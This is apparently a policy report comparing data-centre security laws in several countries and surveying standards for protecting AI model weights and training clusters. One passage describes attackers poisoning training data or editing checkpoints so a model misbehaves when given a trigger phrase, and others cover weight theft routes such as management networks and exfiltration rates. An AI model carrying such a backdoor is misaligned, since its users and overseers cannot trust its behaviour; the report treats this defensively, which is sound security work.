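### Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make larger data centres an essential service in British law, but was still before Parliament in early December 2026. The government introduced it on 12 November 2025 and the House of Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The House of Lords then amended it. The Commons considered the amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*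 (2026) gives 7 December as the date of the next Lords debate.

The Bill amends the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, which already bind operators of essential services such as electricity, water and healthcare, and place lighter duties on cloud companies. The regulations do not cover data centre buildings themselves. The government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, but that designation, like the American one, created no security duties. *Data centres*, a UK government policy paper updated in March 2026, acknowledges that the industry has "no minimum requirements for cyber security or operational resilience".

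The Bill defines a data centre service as providing a physical structure with an area for housing, connecting and operating IT equipment, along with supporting infrastructure, which includes the electricity supply, cooling, fire control, security and backup systems. A landlord that owns no servers can therefore be an operator of an essential service, and its chillers and generators are part of what it must protect.

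Britain would measure a data centre's size by its "rated IT load", the power supplied to the installed computing equipment in normal operation. The threshold is 1 MW for most data centres and 10 MW for sites that serve only their owner's IT needs, which the law firm BCLP's *Meeting the cyber security challenge* describes as run on an "enterprise basis". NERC's August draft starts at 50 MW and counts all the site's load, so Britain would regulate colocation buildings about one-fiftieth the size of the smallest sites the draft covers.

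A British site also could not avoid the duty by generating its own power, because its rated IT load is the same whatever the power source. *Data centres* (2026), a House of Commons Library briefing by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, describes a new voluntary covenant that would let "exceptionally strategic" data centres run on gas turbines or other on-site generation while they wait for a grid connection.

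Ministers chose the thresholds to cover "medium and large third party data centres and very large enterprise centres" but not small operators, according to the committee transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). A higher threshold for single-company sites makes some sense because a failure there affects the owner first, while a colocation building may hold the systems of hundreds of companies.

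However, the government's main example of harm fits these thresholds poorly. In a heatwave in July 2022, two data centres serving a National Health Service trust failed. Three hospitals lost most of their clinical computer systems, and the trust had £1.4 million in unplanned technology costs. The trust appears to have run both data centres itself, and they were almost certainly far smaller than 10 MW, so the new data centre duties would not have applied to them. The trust has duties under the 2018 Regulations as a healthcare provider, but a company outside the regulated sectors could run an equally important small data centre without any such duties.

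Baroness Kidron proposed closing that gap with an amendment, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), that would cover a data centre of any size if the regulator thought an incident there was likely to have a significant effect on the economy or daily life. This test follows the logic of an essential-service law more closely than a megawatt threshold does. But a company would have to wait for the regulator to assess how much the country depended on it, whereas it can find its rated load from its own equipment list.

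### What British operators would have to do

The regulator would be Ofcom, which already supervises broadcasting and telecommunications. The Bill first gave the role to Ofcom and the technology secretary jointly, according to the law firm Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, but in February 2026 the government proposed that Ofcom should do it alone. Ten operators earn 80 per cent of the industry's revenue and control two-thirds of its working capacity, which limits the size of the task. Sites that handle secret or top secret government data are exempt, as are services provided by the intelligence agencies.

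Operators would have three months from designation to give Ofcom their names, addresses and contacts. Their main duty would be to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to the systems on which the service relies, and to keep the service running when something goes wrong. This duty sets an objective and has none of the fixed deadlines found in the CIP standards. It also has no explicit rule requiring multi-factor authentication, so if an operator let a technician adjust a chiller with only a password, Ofcom would have to argue that the measure was inadequate. A statutory code of practice and any detailed duties that ministers add later would help Ofcom make that argument.

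Incident reports are due in two stages. The operator sends a basic notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident, and a fuller report within 72 hours. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority, receives both. The operator must then identify the customers whom the incident has probably harmed and tell them what happened. Such a notice looks much like a fraudster's email, especially if it asks people to change passwords, so Business Quarter reports advice to agree on a trusted channel beforehand. (The advice comes from Exclaimer, which sells email products.)

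For data centres, the reporting test is unusually broad. It covers incidents that had, or "could have had", a significant impact on the security of the operator's systems, on the continuity of the service, or otherwise "in the UK". An unexplained transfer of several hundred megawatts of load to backup generators might qualify even if every computer kept running, because it could have disturbed the grid. It might not count as a substantial incident under CISA's proposed rule in the United States.

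The drawback of requiring near-miss reports is that many events could have been serious. Data centres have spare pumps, batteries and generators so that one failure does no harm, and an operator might reasonably ask whether to report each failure. Baroness Neville-Jones tabled an amendment, published by UK Parliament, to delete "could have had" from the data centre definition. Ministers plan to define a significant impact in later regulations. A narrower near-miss test, perhaps limited to failures that left no working backup, would keep most of the useful reports. Meanwhile, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that the government has widened the general reporting test by adding to the data that providers must consider.

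Ofcom could demand information, enter and inspect premises, interview staff, order interim security measures and impose fines, including daily fines for a continuing breach. As introduced, the Bill set maximum fines of £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover for the more serious breaches and £10 million or 2 per cent for the rest, whichever is greater in each case. A company with a turnover of £10 billion could be fined up to £400 million for one serious breach. NERC's maximum depends on how many days a violation lasts, not on the company's size.

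The Bill also covers some of the suppliers that NERC can regulate only through their customers. It applies to medium and large managed service providers, which run other companies' IT systems remotely, and lets regulators designate individual "critical suppliers". If one company maintained the cooling controls at dozens of sites, a regulator might be able to impose obligations on it directly. The Bill separately regulates large load controllers. In Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, a record of the Lords debate, the government describes these as organisations that manage electricity flows to or from smart appliances. Software that pauses a 200 MW training run has a similar effect on the grid, but a rack of AI chips would not normally be called a smart appliance.

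In October the government tabled a further clause on AI companies. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes powers to inspect developers anywhere in the world and make them test their models. The developer of an AI model used by a data centre could come within the Bill as a critical supplier. Smith objects that the clause might delay British access to new models and, fairly, that ministers introduced it too late for proper scrutiny. The clause would apply to developers that supply regulated services, so its purpose differs from protecting model weights at a developer's own training site.

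None of the new data centre duties is in force. After the Bill becomes law, ministers must still bring them into effect through secondary legislation. In *Regulating data centres*, the law firm Gowling WLG expects a lead-in period while the government writes codes of practice.

### The European Union's NIS2 Directive

The EU acted earlier, adopting the NIS2 Directive in December 2022 and giving member states until 17 October 2024 to put it into national law. NIS2 lists data centre services in its most critical group of sectors, alongside energy and transport. Its definition of these services resembles the British one and includes the facilities for power distribution and environmental control.

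Coverage depends mainly on the size of the company. NIS2 generally applies to a data centre company with at least 50 staff, or with a turnover and balance sheet that both exceed €10 million. The financial test matters because data centres need few staff. A £10 billion campus in northern England, with up to ten data centres, is expected to create only 400 permanent jobs on site (Clark et al.). Large data centre companies, usually those with at least 250 staff or with both a turnover above €50 million and a balance sheet above €43 million, are "essential entities". National authorities can inspect and audit them without any sign of a breach. Medium-sized companies are "important entities", which the authorities check only when they have evidence of a problem.

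Companies must manage risks to the systems they use "for their operations or for the provision of their services". The directive lists ten areas, including incident handling, backups, supply chains and access control. The European Commission set out much more detailed requirements for data centres, cloud companies and several other digital businesses in Implementing Regulation 2024/2690. The regulation requires them to separate their networks, test their security and protect their facilities against failures of electricity, water, ventilation and air conditioning.

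The regulation requires multi-factor authentication "where appropriate", depending on how sensitive the system is. A company that decides it is inappropriate for a chiller technician's login must document its reasons. This is a sensible compromise between a fixed rule and a general objective, because an auditor can challenge those reasons even if no one has misused the login.

A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month of that notification. Under the implementing regulation, significant incidents for a data centre service include a complete outage of any length, more than an hour of limited availability, and compromised physical access to the building. A switch to generators that left customers unaffected would not meet any of those tests.

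Another test covers an incident that has exposed, or could expose, the trade secrets "of the relevant entity". A covered company's own model weights should qualify if it stores them on its own servers. If the weights belong to a tenant, the landlord's duty to report would have to rest on a different test, such as a breach of the building's physical security.

Under NIS2, a company's management body must also approve its security measures, oversee them and take training, and member states must ensure that the body's members can be held liable for infringements. If an essential entity ignores an order to fix a problem, the authorities can seek to temporarily ban its chief executive from exercising managerial functions. These duties fall on people who can approve a budget, which a named compliance manager may be unable to do. British peers have also debated personal liability, according to SC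 Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*.

Each country must set its maximum fine for essential entities to at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For important entities, the maximum must be at least €7 million or 1.4 per cent of worldwide turnover, again whichever is greater.

Most EU governments missed the 2024 deadline for writing NIS2 into national law. The Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states that November, and in May 2025 it sent 19 of them a formal opinion for still not notifying it of full transposition. The delay matters more for data centres than for most industries, because a data centre company is regulated by the country of its main EU establishment, wherever its buildings are. A company based in a country that has not transposed NIS2 could run a site in one that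 has without facing enforceable NIS2 duties in either. Even when both countries have transposed it, an inspector may need help from a foreign authority to inspect a site's generators.

The Commission has since proposed to simplify the system. Its digital omnibus of November 2025 would let companies report incidents under several EU laws through a single portal. Its proposed amendments to NIS2, published in January 2026, would clarify the rules on jurisdiction and lower compliance costs for a new class of "small mid-cap" companies. Neither proposal changes anyone's duties until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

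### Germany's 3.5 MW threshold

Germany's NIS2 law took effect on 6 December 2025, nearly 14 months late. It combines the EU's test for companies with an older German test for individual sites. A company with 60 staff and a 2 MW data centre has the ordinary NIS2 duties. If a site is large enough to count as a critical facility, its operator has additional duties.

Germany's critical infrastructure ordinance measures a colocation data centre by its contractually agreed power. In January 2022 the government lowered the threshold from 5 MW to 3.5 MW. Contracted power is a practical measure because the operator knows about a new lease months before the tenant's servers arrive. It also avoids disputes about whether a half-empty hall counts as large.

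In Germany, the operator of a critical facility must run systems that detect attacks and must prove compliance to the Federal Office for Information Security, generally every three years, through audits or certificates. This higher tier shows how a regulator can apply basic duties widely and reserve expensive checks for larger sites. British operators may eventually face similar demands, but the Bill leaves much of that detail to later regulations.

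### Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which Parliament extended to data storage and processing in 2021, covers data centres based on who their customers are and sets no megawatt threshold. A data centre is covered if a company uses it mainly to provide storage or processing commercially to a government body. It is also covered if it handles "business critical data", such as bulk personal records or operational information, for the operator of another critical asset. In either case, the Act covers the data centre only if the provider knows that it serves such a customer.

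Critical infrastructure operators, such as hospitals and banks, must take reasonable steps to tell a provider that it holds their business critical data. The law places this duty on operators because a provider that leases space often cannot see who relies on it. The duty works less well when several contracts separate the operator from the provider.

Covered operators must supply ownership and operational details for a non-public government register. They have 12 hours to report a cyber incident that significantly affects the asset's availability, and 72 hours to report other relevant incidents. They must also have a risk management programme that covers cyberattacks, physical threats, staff, suppliers and natural hazards. For the cyber part, they can choose among several existing frameworks, including ISO 27001. Each year they must send the regulator a board-approved report on the programme.

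Australia's ordinary fines are small by European standards and do not rise with turnover. At the rate that applied from November 2024, a corporation that failed to report an incident could be fined at most about A$82,500. The government's emergency powers are much stronger. If a serious cyber incident threatens the national interest and the operator will not or cannot deal with it, the home affairs minister can order the operator to act. As a last resort, if the prime minister and the defence minister agree, Australia's signals intelligence agency can intervene directly in the operator's systems.

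Parliament widened the Act in November 2024. The government can now issue some directions under the Act after incidents other than cyberattacks, and can order a company to correct a seriously deficient risk programme. Technology companies had opposed direct intervention, arguing that outsiders might damage a complex network they did not understand. That objection is serious in a live data centre, where a wrong command to the cooling system could stop thousands of servers. It is a good reason to use the power to give orders long before the power to take over.

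### Singapore's licences for major data centres

In October 2023, a cooling failure at an Equinix data centre disrupted DBS and Citibank, showing Singapore's dependence on such facilities. A contractor had sent a wrong signal to the chilled-water system during planned work. About 2.5 million payment and cash-machine transactions failed that day.

Singapore's government published advisory guidelines for data centres and cloud services in February 2025. In October 2026, Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill, which imposes binding rules. Lee (2026) reports in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* that about two-thirds of Singapore's 70 data centres will need a "foundational digital infrastructure" licence. The rules cover security, resilience and energy efficiency. The regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, can fine a company up to S$1 million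 or 10 per cent of its turnover in Singapore. It can also act against operators that break promises about economic benefits.

Unlike NERC registration, a licence is permission to operate, which gives the regulator extra leverage. Singapore also has little spare land or power and has rationed new data centre capacity since 2019, so an operator with a poor record may worry more about getting its next project approved than about a fine.

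### The five regimes compared

| Regime | Trigger | Standard | Check | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (Bill, December 2026) | 1 MW of rated IT load, or 10 MW for a single-company site | Appropriate and proportionate measures | Ofcom inspections and information demands | Up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover in the Bill as introduced |
| EU (applies through national law) | Medium or large company that provides data centre services | Ten areas of risk management, with detailed technical rules | Inspections and audits, lighter for important entities | Maximum of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for essential entities |
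| Germany (in force) | EU company test, plus 3.5 MW of contracted power for critical facilities | EU duties, plus attack detection at critical facilities | Proof every three years for critical facilities | Up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
| Australia (in force) | Service to government or to operators of critical assets | Risk programme covering all hazards | Annual report approved by the board | Modest fines, with emergency directions and intervention |
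| Singapore (Bill passed, October 2026) | Major data centre that needs a licence | Security, resilience and energy-efficiency rules | Licensing and supervision by the regulator | Up to S$1 million or 10% of Singapore turnover |

A colocation data centre with 5 MW of contracted computing load and a hospital group among its tenants would probably be covered in Britain, Germany and Australia, though in Australia coverage would depend on the hospital group's data rather than the computing load. NERC's draft would not cover it.

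### A 200 MW site with no outside customers

If an AI developer owned and ran the 200 MW site described above, Britain's rules would cover it. Even if cooling took a sixth of the power, the computing load would be about 167 MW, far above the 10 MW threshold for a single-company site. Ofcom could demand information and inspect the cooling and backup-power controls.

How much Ofcom could require is less clear. "Proportionate" measures depend on the risk, and the developer could argue that a day's pause in training harms nobody else. If so, installing spare chillers would be a commercial choice. The duty also concerns the systems on which the data centre service relies, and that service is the provision of a building, power and cooling. It therefore clearly covers the door locks but may not cover the accounts that can reach the model weights, although Ofcom could argue that at a single-company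 site the computers and the building form one operation.

EU law would probably not cover the site in its own right. A recital to NIS2 says that "data centre service" should not apply to data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. Recitals guide interpretation rather than create rules, but this one is explicit. The law might still cover the developer as a company if it sells cloud services in the EU from other sites. Its duties would then extend to the systems it uses for its operations, which should include the training computers and the model weights.

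British law would clearly cover the building but might not cover the model weights. EU law might cover the weights through the developer's other business, but without that business it would not cover the building. The site would probably not be a critical facility in Germany either, because the 3.5 MW threshold applies to data centres that house other companies' equipment.

Australia's ordinary test would exclude the site because the developer sells no storage or processing from it, although the minister might be able to bring the site under the law by declaring it critical for reasons of national security or economic stability. Singapore's position is the least certain. Its 2024 cybersecurity amendments applied the term "foundational digital infrastructure" to cloud and data centre services that companies provide to others, and if the new licence uses the term in the same way, an in-house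 site may not need one. The developer might also earn little in Singapore from a site used only for training, and a fine based on local turnover would then be a weak deterrent.

Several of these answers would change if the developer leased the building. A landlord that let the whole building to the developer would be providing a data centre service to someone else, so it would be covered in Britain at 1 MW, in the EU if it met the size test, and in Germany as the operator of a critical facility. Australia would still exclude it unless the developer was a government body or ran a critical asset. The EU's distinction between owning and leasing is hard to justify for a site of this size, because the computers, the neighbours and the value of the weights would be the same either way. A developer might choose to own its building to avoid these obligations, though the cost of compliance is probably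 too small to drive such a large decision.

None of these laws sets a ride-through requirement, so the site's computers could still leave the grid together after an ordinary line fault.

### Enforcement so far

No regulator appears to have publicly fined a data centre operator for a security failure under any of these laws. The new duties in Britain and Singapore are too recent for a case to be likely. Most EU countries began late, and national authorities first had to find and register thousands of companies. Australia has had enforceable duties for longer, but its regulator spent the early years mainly on guidance and education. The lack of public fines is also weak evidence of inaction, since a regulator can order repairs without announcing it.

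Regulators have imposed the closest comparable penalties under other laws and on other companies. After the 2023 cooling failure and several earlier disruptions, Singapore's financial regulator barred DBS from non-essential IT changes for six months. The regulator supervised the bank, so it could act against DBS more easily than against Equinix, which ran the data centre. In March 2025, Britain's data protection regulator fined Advanced, a software supplier to the health service, £3.07 million over a ransomware attack that had disrupted care in 2022. The hackers had entered through a customer account without multi-factor authentication. The regulator could act because the hackers took personal data, and it would have had a much weaker case if they had only switched off the cooling.

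## Protecting AI models and computing clusters

Grid standards do not cover the theft of an AI model, and essential-service laws cover it only in some circumstances. Other standards and laws deal with the model itself, but many are unfinished, and most of the binding ones apply to the developer or contractor rather than the building's owner.

### What a training cluster holds

To train a model, software runs data through it in batches and adjusts the weights slightly after each one. A large training run takes weeks or months. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft NIST publication, reports that hardware at this scale fails every day and sometimes every hour. One failed machine can halt the run, so developers save checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model from which training can resume.

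A thief can take a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, as easily as the finished weights, and the last checkpoints of a run are worth nearly as much as the final model. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a single drive. A full checkpoint may be several times larger because it also contains the optimizer state, but a thief who only wants to use the model can leave that behind.

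The cluster also holds training data, which is costly to collect and clean and may include personal or licensed material.

Training runs also need protection from tampering. An intruder who alters some of the data, or edits a checkpoint before the run resumes from it, could make the model less capable or make it misbehave only when it receives a particular phrase. A developer that notices something odd may blame the hardware, because defective chips also produce wrong results without any error message.

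A rule that covered only the data centre building would not protect everything a rival wants. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems, some of which a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen could reveal. Developers also sometimes still keep model weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, though this is becoming less common, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

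### Who has stolen or sabotaged AI work

Many of the best-known cases involve people who already had access. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than 1,000 files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. According to prosecutors, he pasted the material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. They said a colleague had scanned his badge at a Google building while he was in China, so the door records falsely showed him there.

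In January 2024 the weights of a version of a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online. The company's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked them. There has also been at least one case of insider sabotage. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a model's training.

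Outsiders have had some success too. The New York Times later reported that in 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where it builds its models. Guo and Tomlinson describe a December 2022 attack on PyTorch, a widely used AI software library, through a malicious package called torchtriton that PyTorch appeared to depend on.

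No public case appears to show a foreign government stealing the complete weights of a leading unreleased model. This is weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because a competent spy would try to leave no trace and the company might not disclose a theft it noticed. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank American Security Project, says that operators rarely disclose physical intrusions into data centres because they have no duty to report them.

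The same report describes how patient state hackers can be. A Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon spent ten months inside a small Massachusetts utility, and China had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. The aim was to prepare for disruption in a conflict over Taiwan, but similar methods would also suit someone trying to steal AI models.

A rival can also imitate a model without breaking in. In distillation, the rival sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The defence is to detect suspicious customers, since better locks or firewalls at the data centre would not help.

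AI companies have a commercial reason to guard their model weights, but Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, that they will still spend too little on security. A backdoor that a foreign state planted for wartime use would not reduce the developer's profits in peacetime, and a company that spends heavily on security can fall behind competitors that do not. The point about profits is more persuasive for sabotage than for theft, since losing an expensive model to a competitor hurts its owner directly.

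### Where the usual standards fit badly

The most detailed public comparison of these risks with existing standards is probably the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). The foundation, a Washington think tank, examined the main standards that a data centre might already use:

- NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its AI Risk Management Framework
- NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls written for federal systems
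- NIST's SP 800-171, for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information
- ISO 27001 and SOC 2, the certification and attestation schemes described earlier
- the control matrices of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body

It tested the standards on a site with one owner and one tenant, used only to train leading models. It concluded that they work well in their intended settings and that many of their controls still apply, but that they were not designed for AI training.

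The first mismatch is in the network. Conventional standards are mostly written for networks where the important traffic passes between the company and the outside world, and where the company can divide its internal network into segments and inspect the traffic between them. In a training cluster, most traffic goes from chip to chip, because the chips must share their adjustments to the model's weights during training. Suppose a 50 MW site has 30,000 chips, each with a 400-gigabit-per-second link. Together the links could carry 12 million gigabits per second, and a firewall that could inspect 1,000 gigabits per second would cover less than 0.01 per cent of that.

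Many clusters also let one machine read another's memory without involving the operating system, so security software that runs on the operating system may not see the transfer. The foundation finds that these networks lack the inspection points expected under the standards.

The operator can still monitor and limit outgoing data. Guo and Tomlinson note that some high-security sites could limit how fast data enters and leaves, and Anthropic announced limits on outgoing data in May 2025. Stealing two terabytes would take about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, but 44 hours over a link limited to 100 megabits per second, even if the thief used all of the capacity. The limit only delays the theft, so someone has to notice it before it finishes. A site that only answered questions in text could work within the 100-megabit limit, since a million words a second, at six bytes each, needs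 48 megabits per second. A site that produced video or shared a training run with another campus would need much faster links.

The management network is a second weakness. This dedicated network connects each server's baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart the machine, change its start-up settings and install firmware remotely. An intruder who takes over the network may reach every server in the cluster. The foundation recommends treating this network as "Tier-0", the category for systems whose compromise would give an intruder control of everything else.

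Firmware, the software built into hardware components, runs beneath the operating system, so malicious firmware can remain after staff reinstall the operating system or replace the disks. Standards usually call for buyers to vet their suppliers, but only a few companies make the main AI hardware, so a buyer that is dissatisfied with a supplier's answers may have no alternative. The American Security Project adds that American companies buy circuit boards, optical components and, more recently, liquid-cooling parts from China. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy institute IAPS, recommends moving the key supply chains to more trusted countries.

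Checkpoints fit poorly under backup rules because each one is both a backup and a portable copy of the model. Those rules are mainly meant to ensure that copies survive, which favours keeping several in different places. But each extra copy of a checkpoint is another target for thieves, and a copy that someone has altered may be worse than none. The foundation finds that existing standards do not adequately address the integrity of checkpoints or access to them.

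Monitoring tools that suit an office network may not keep up with a cluster's data rates. If a 300 MW site earns $360,000 an hour, as assumed earlier, shutting it down for three days to investigate an alarm would cost about $26 million, so an operator might reasonably hesitate to do so over a single strange login. The foundation therefore recommends that operators agree on names for AI-specific incidents, such as checkpoint poisoning, and write a response plan for each in advance.

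It also warns that ordinary data centre standards seldom recommend enough protection against emanations, the electromagnetic signals equipment gives off, which a well-equipped spy might read from nearby. Only a very capable attacker would try this, but shielding is much easier to install before the building is finished.

Some of these gaps come from unclear interpretation more than from missing rules. SP 800-53 already calls for organisations to protect stored information and control communications at important internal boundaries, and a careful security team could apply both controls to checkpoints today. But the catalogue does not define a checkpoint or specify where the important boundaries in a training cluster lie, so another team could treat the checkpoint store as an ordinary file server and still satisfy an assessor.

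### NIST's overlays

The foundation proposes an overlay, which adapts an existing catalogue of controls to a particular technology by adding, removing or explaining some of them. It would start from the SP 800-53 controls for high-impact systems and record where a training cluster needs a substitute. For instance, the control on internal boundaries might become a requirement to log and limit every transfer out of checkpoint storage. This would take less work than a new standard, and assessors already know the catalogue. But where no suitable technology exists, as with inspecting traffic between chips, an overlay can only record the gap and offer a second-best measure.

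NIST has been developing overlays for AI since 2025. It renamed the project in October 2026, following an executive order directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses: AI assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

The latest draft on NIST's project page, from January 2026, is an annotated outline that NIST (2026) published for discussion at a workshop. It covers predictive models, which mostly classify things or make forecasts. The planned overlay for developers would be more relevant to model weights, but none of the five overlays specifically covers the hardware of a training cluster.

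Guo and Tomlinson wrote their July 2026 draft for a separate NIST project on AI data centres. They examine how these centres differ from scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has an overlay. They call firmware tampering one of the most significant threats and conclude that there are still no established standards specifically for AI data centre security. The draft excludes the building, power and cooling controls, staff and supply chain, some of which another NIST project will cover. At a July workshop held as part of the same effort, NIST was still gathering views and discussing future directions. Public comments on the draft closed on 25 September.

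Federal agencies must follow NIST's standards for most of their own systems, but even a finished overlay would only be guidance for a private company.

### RAND's five security levels

An overlay also needs to specify which attackers it should stop, because protection that would stop a lone hacker may be useless against a foreign intelligence service. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed a scale for this in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND. They identified 38 ways to attack a model's weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each one, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker that each should stop.

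| Level | Attack it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur's attempt | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A cybercrime group or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A standard operation by a leading state agency | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
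| SL5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The lower levels are mostly good ordinary practice. At SL3, a developer should keep the weights on a few tightly controlled systems, give fewer people access to them and run a programme to detect disloyal insiders. The highest levels call for isolated networks and specialised hardware. The RAND team judged in 2024 that no developer could reach SL5 without government help.

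Defining a security level by the attacker it must stop keeps the requirement valid when a particular control becomes obsolete. It also makes compliance hard to prove, since a site that has never faced a thousand-person operation cannot show that it would survive one. An assessor would have to rely on RAND's recommended controls for each level, which the report describes as preliminary. The boundaries between levels will also shift as AI reduces the resources an attack requires. If ten specialists with good AI tools can now do the work of a hundred, a site that met SL3 in 2024 may no longer stop a cybercrime group.

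Several groups have since built on the scale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project to write a plan and a standard for SL5, with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, data centre operators and chip suppliers. The first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is an overlay on SP 800-53 with 43 controls in ten families. It aims for protection against nation states by 2028 or 2029 and begins with work that companies must plan years ahead, such as constructing buildings, ordering hardware and developing staff. If a developer waits for the final standard, its newest campus may be unable to meet it.

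RAND extended the idea to algorithmic insights in July 2026, with 44 kinds of attack and a matching set of five levels. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* considers the easier task of running a finished model without training it. It concludes that operators could build highly secure sites for this with proven technology if they accepted fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. Those limits would suit a government agency better than the operator of a public chatbot.

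Leading developers have said more about their security goals than about their results. When Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard in May 2025, it said the measures should protect its weights against most attackers, roughly the aim of SL3, but excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 used RAND's scale to recommend that the industry adopt SL2 to SL4 for increasingly dangerous capabilities, with SL4 for models that could automate AI research. It did not claim that Google had reached those levels. No leading developer appears to have claimed SL5 or published an outside assessment of itself against the full scale.

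### Security through defence contracts

RAND's scale is voluntary, but Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a similar framework, covering physical security and cybersecurity, for the AI it acquires, and then to make contractors follow it. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the framework must draw on existing documents such as NIST's SP 800 series, so a NIST overlay could become binding through a contract. The strictest requirements must protect the models that capable attackers want most at a level similar to national security systems, the government's most sensitive computers.

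The duty would apply to any company with a Pentagon contract or other agreement to develop, deploy, store or host covered AI. This clearly includes a developer that sells a model to the Pentagon and a cloud company that hosts it under its own agreement with the department. A landlord that only leases a building to either of them has no such agreement, so the duty would not apply to it unless the Pentagon requires its contractors to pass the terms on.

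The protection extends to a covered system's weights, training data and training methods, but only after the Pentagon has acquired the system. A contract for an older model would not cover the developer's newest model, which it may still be testing and which a foreign state might most want to steal.

Section 1513 also sets no date for the framework or the contract terms. The only deadline it fixed was 16 June 2026, for a progress report to Congress. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* compares Section 1513 with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which grades the security of defence contractors. That scheme also began with a defence authorisation act, for fiscal year 2020, and its requirements started to appear in contracts only in November 2025.

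The Pentagon must also weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. In *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) suspect that the Pentagon will favour speed, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department in a January strategy memo that "speed wins".

If the terms do enter contracts, the government will be able to penalise contractors that break them. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Justice Department reached settlements throughout 2025 with contractors that had accepted cybersecurity terms but not done enough to comply.

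Other federal measures impose no duty on companies. The same act directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI systems from theft and sabotage by foreign states, according to Legis1, a legislative information service. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, orders agencies to plan high-security AI computing facilities for the government's own use. It also offers "willing" companies help with threat intelligence, staff vetting and data centre security.

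Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana proposed a more practical step that month. Her *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have the Pentagon build and test highly secure AI data centres, estimate their cost and assess whether existing security frameworks are good enough. Private operators would not have to copy the designs, but regulators would gain evidence they now lack, especially on cost.

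The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill for fiscal year 2027 on 8 December. Houchin's amendment would have placed the programme in the bill's research title. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) does not list the programme in that title's contents, but it does list a pilot of automated tools for managing data security in AI systems.

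### Duties on developers in California, New York and the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers with or without a government contract. Its main security duty covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders and outsiders. They must then follow it or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than a 300 MW site would earn in three hours on the earlier revenue assumption.

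The California law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer could comply by promising little and keeping its promises. Publishing the promises still has some value because customers and competitors can compare them, and a false statement is itself a violation. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, but theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government stole a developer's best model and no such harm followed, the developer would not have to report the theft to California.

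The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor and legislators agreed on in December 2025 closely follows California's approach, but it requires incident reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Basumallik and colleagues describe both states' laws as transparency requirements without substantive thresholds, which is fair as far as security is concerned.

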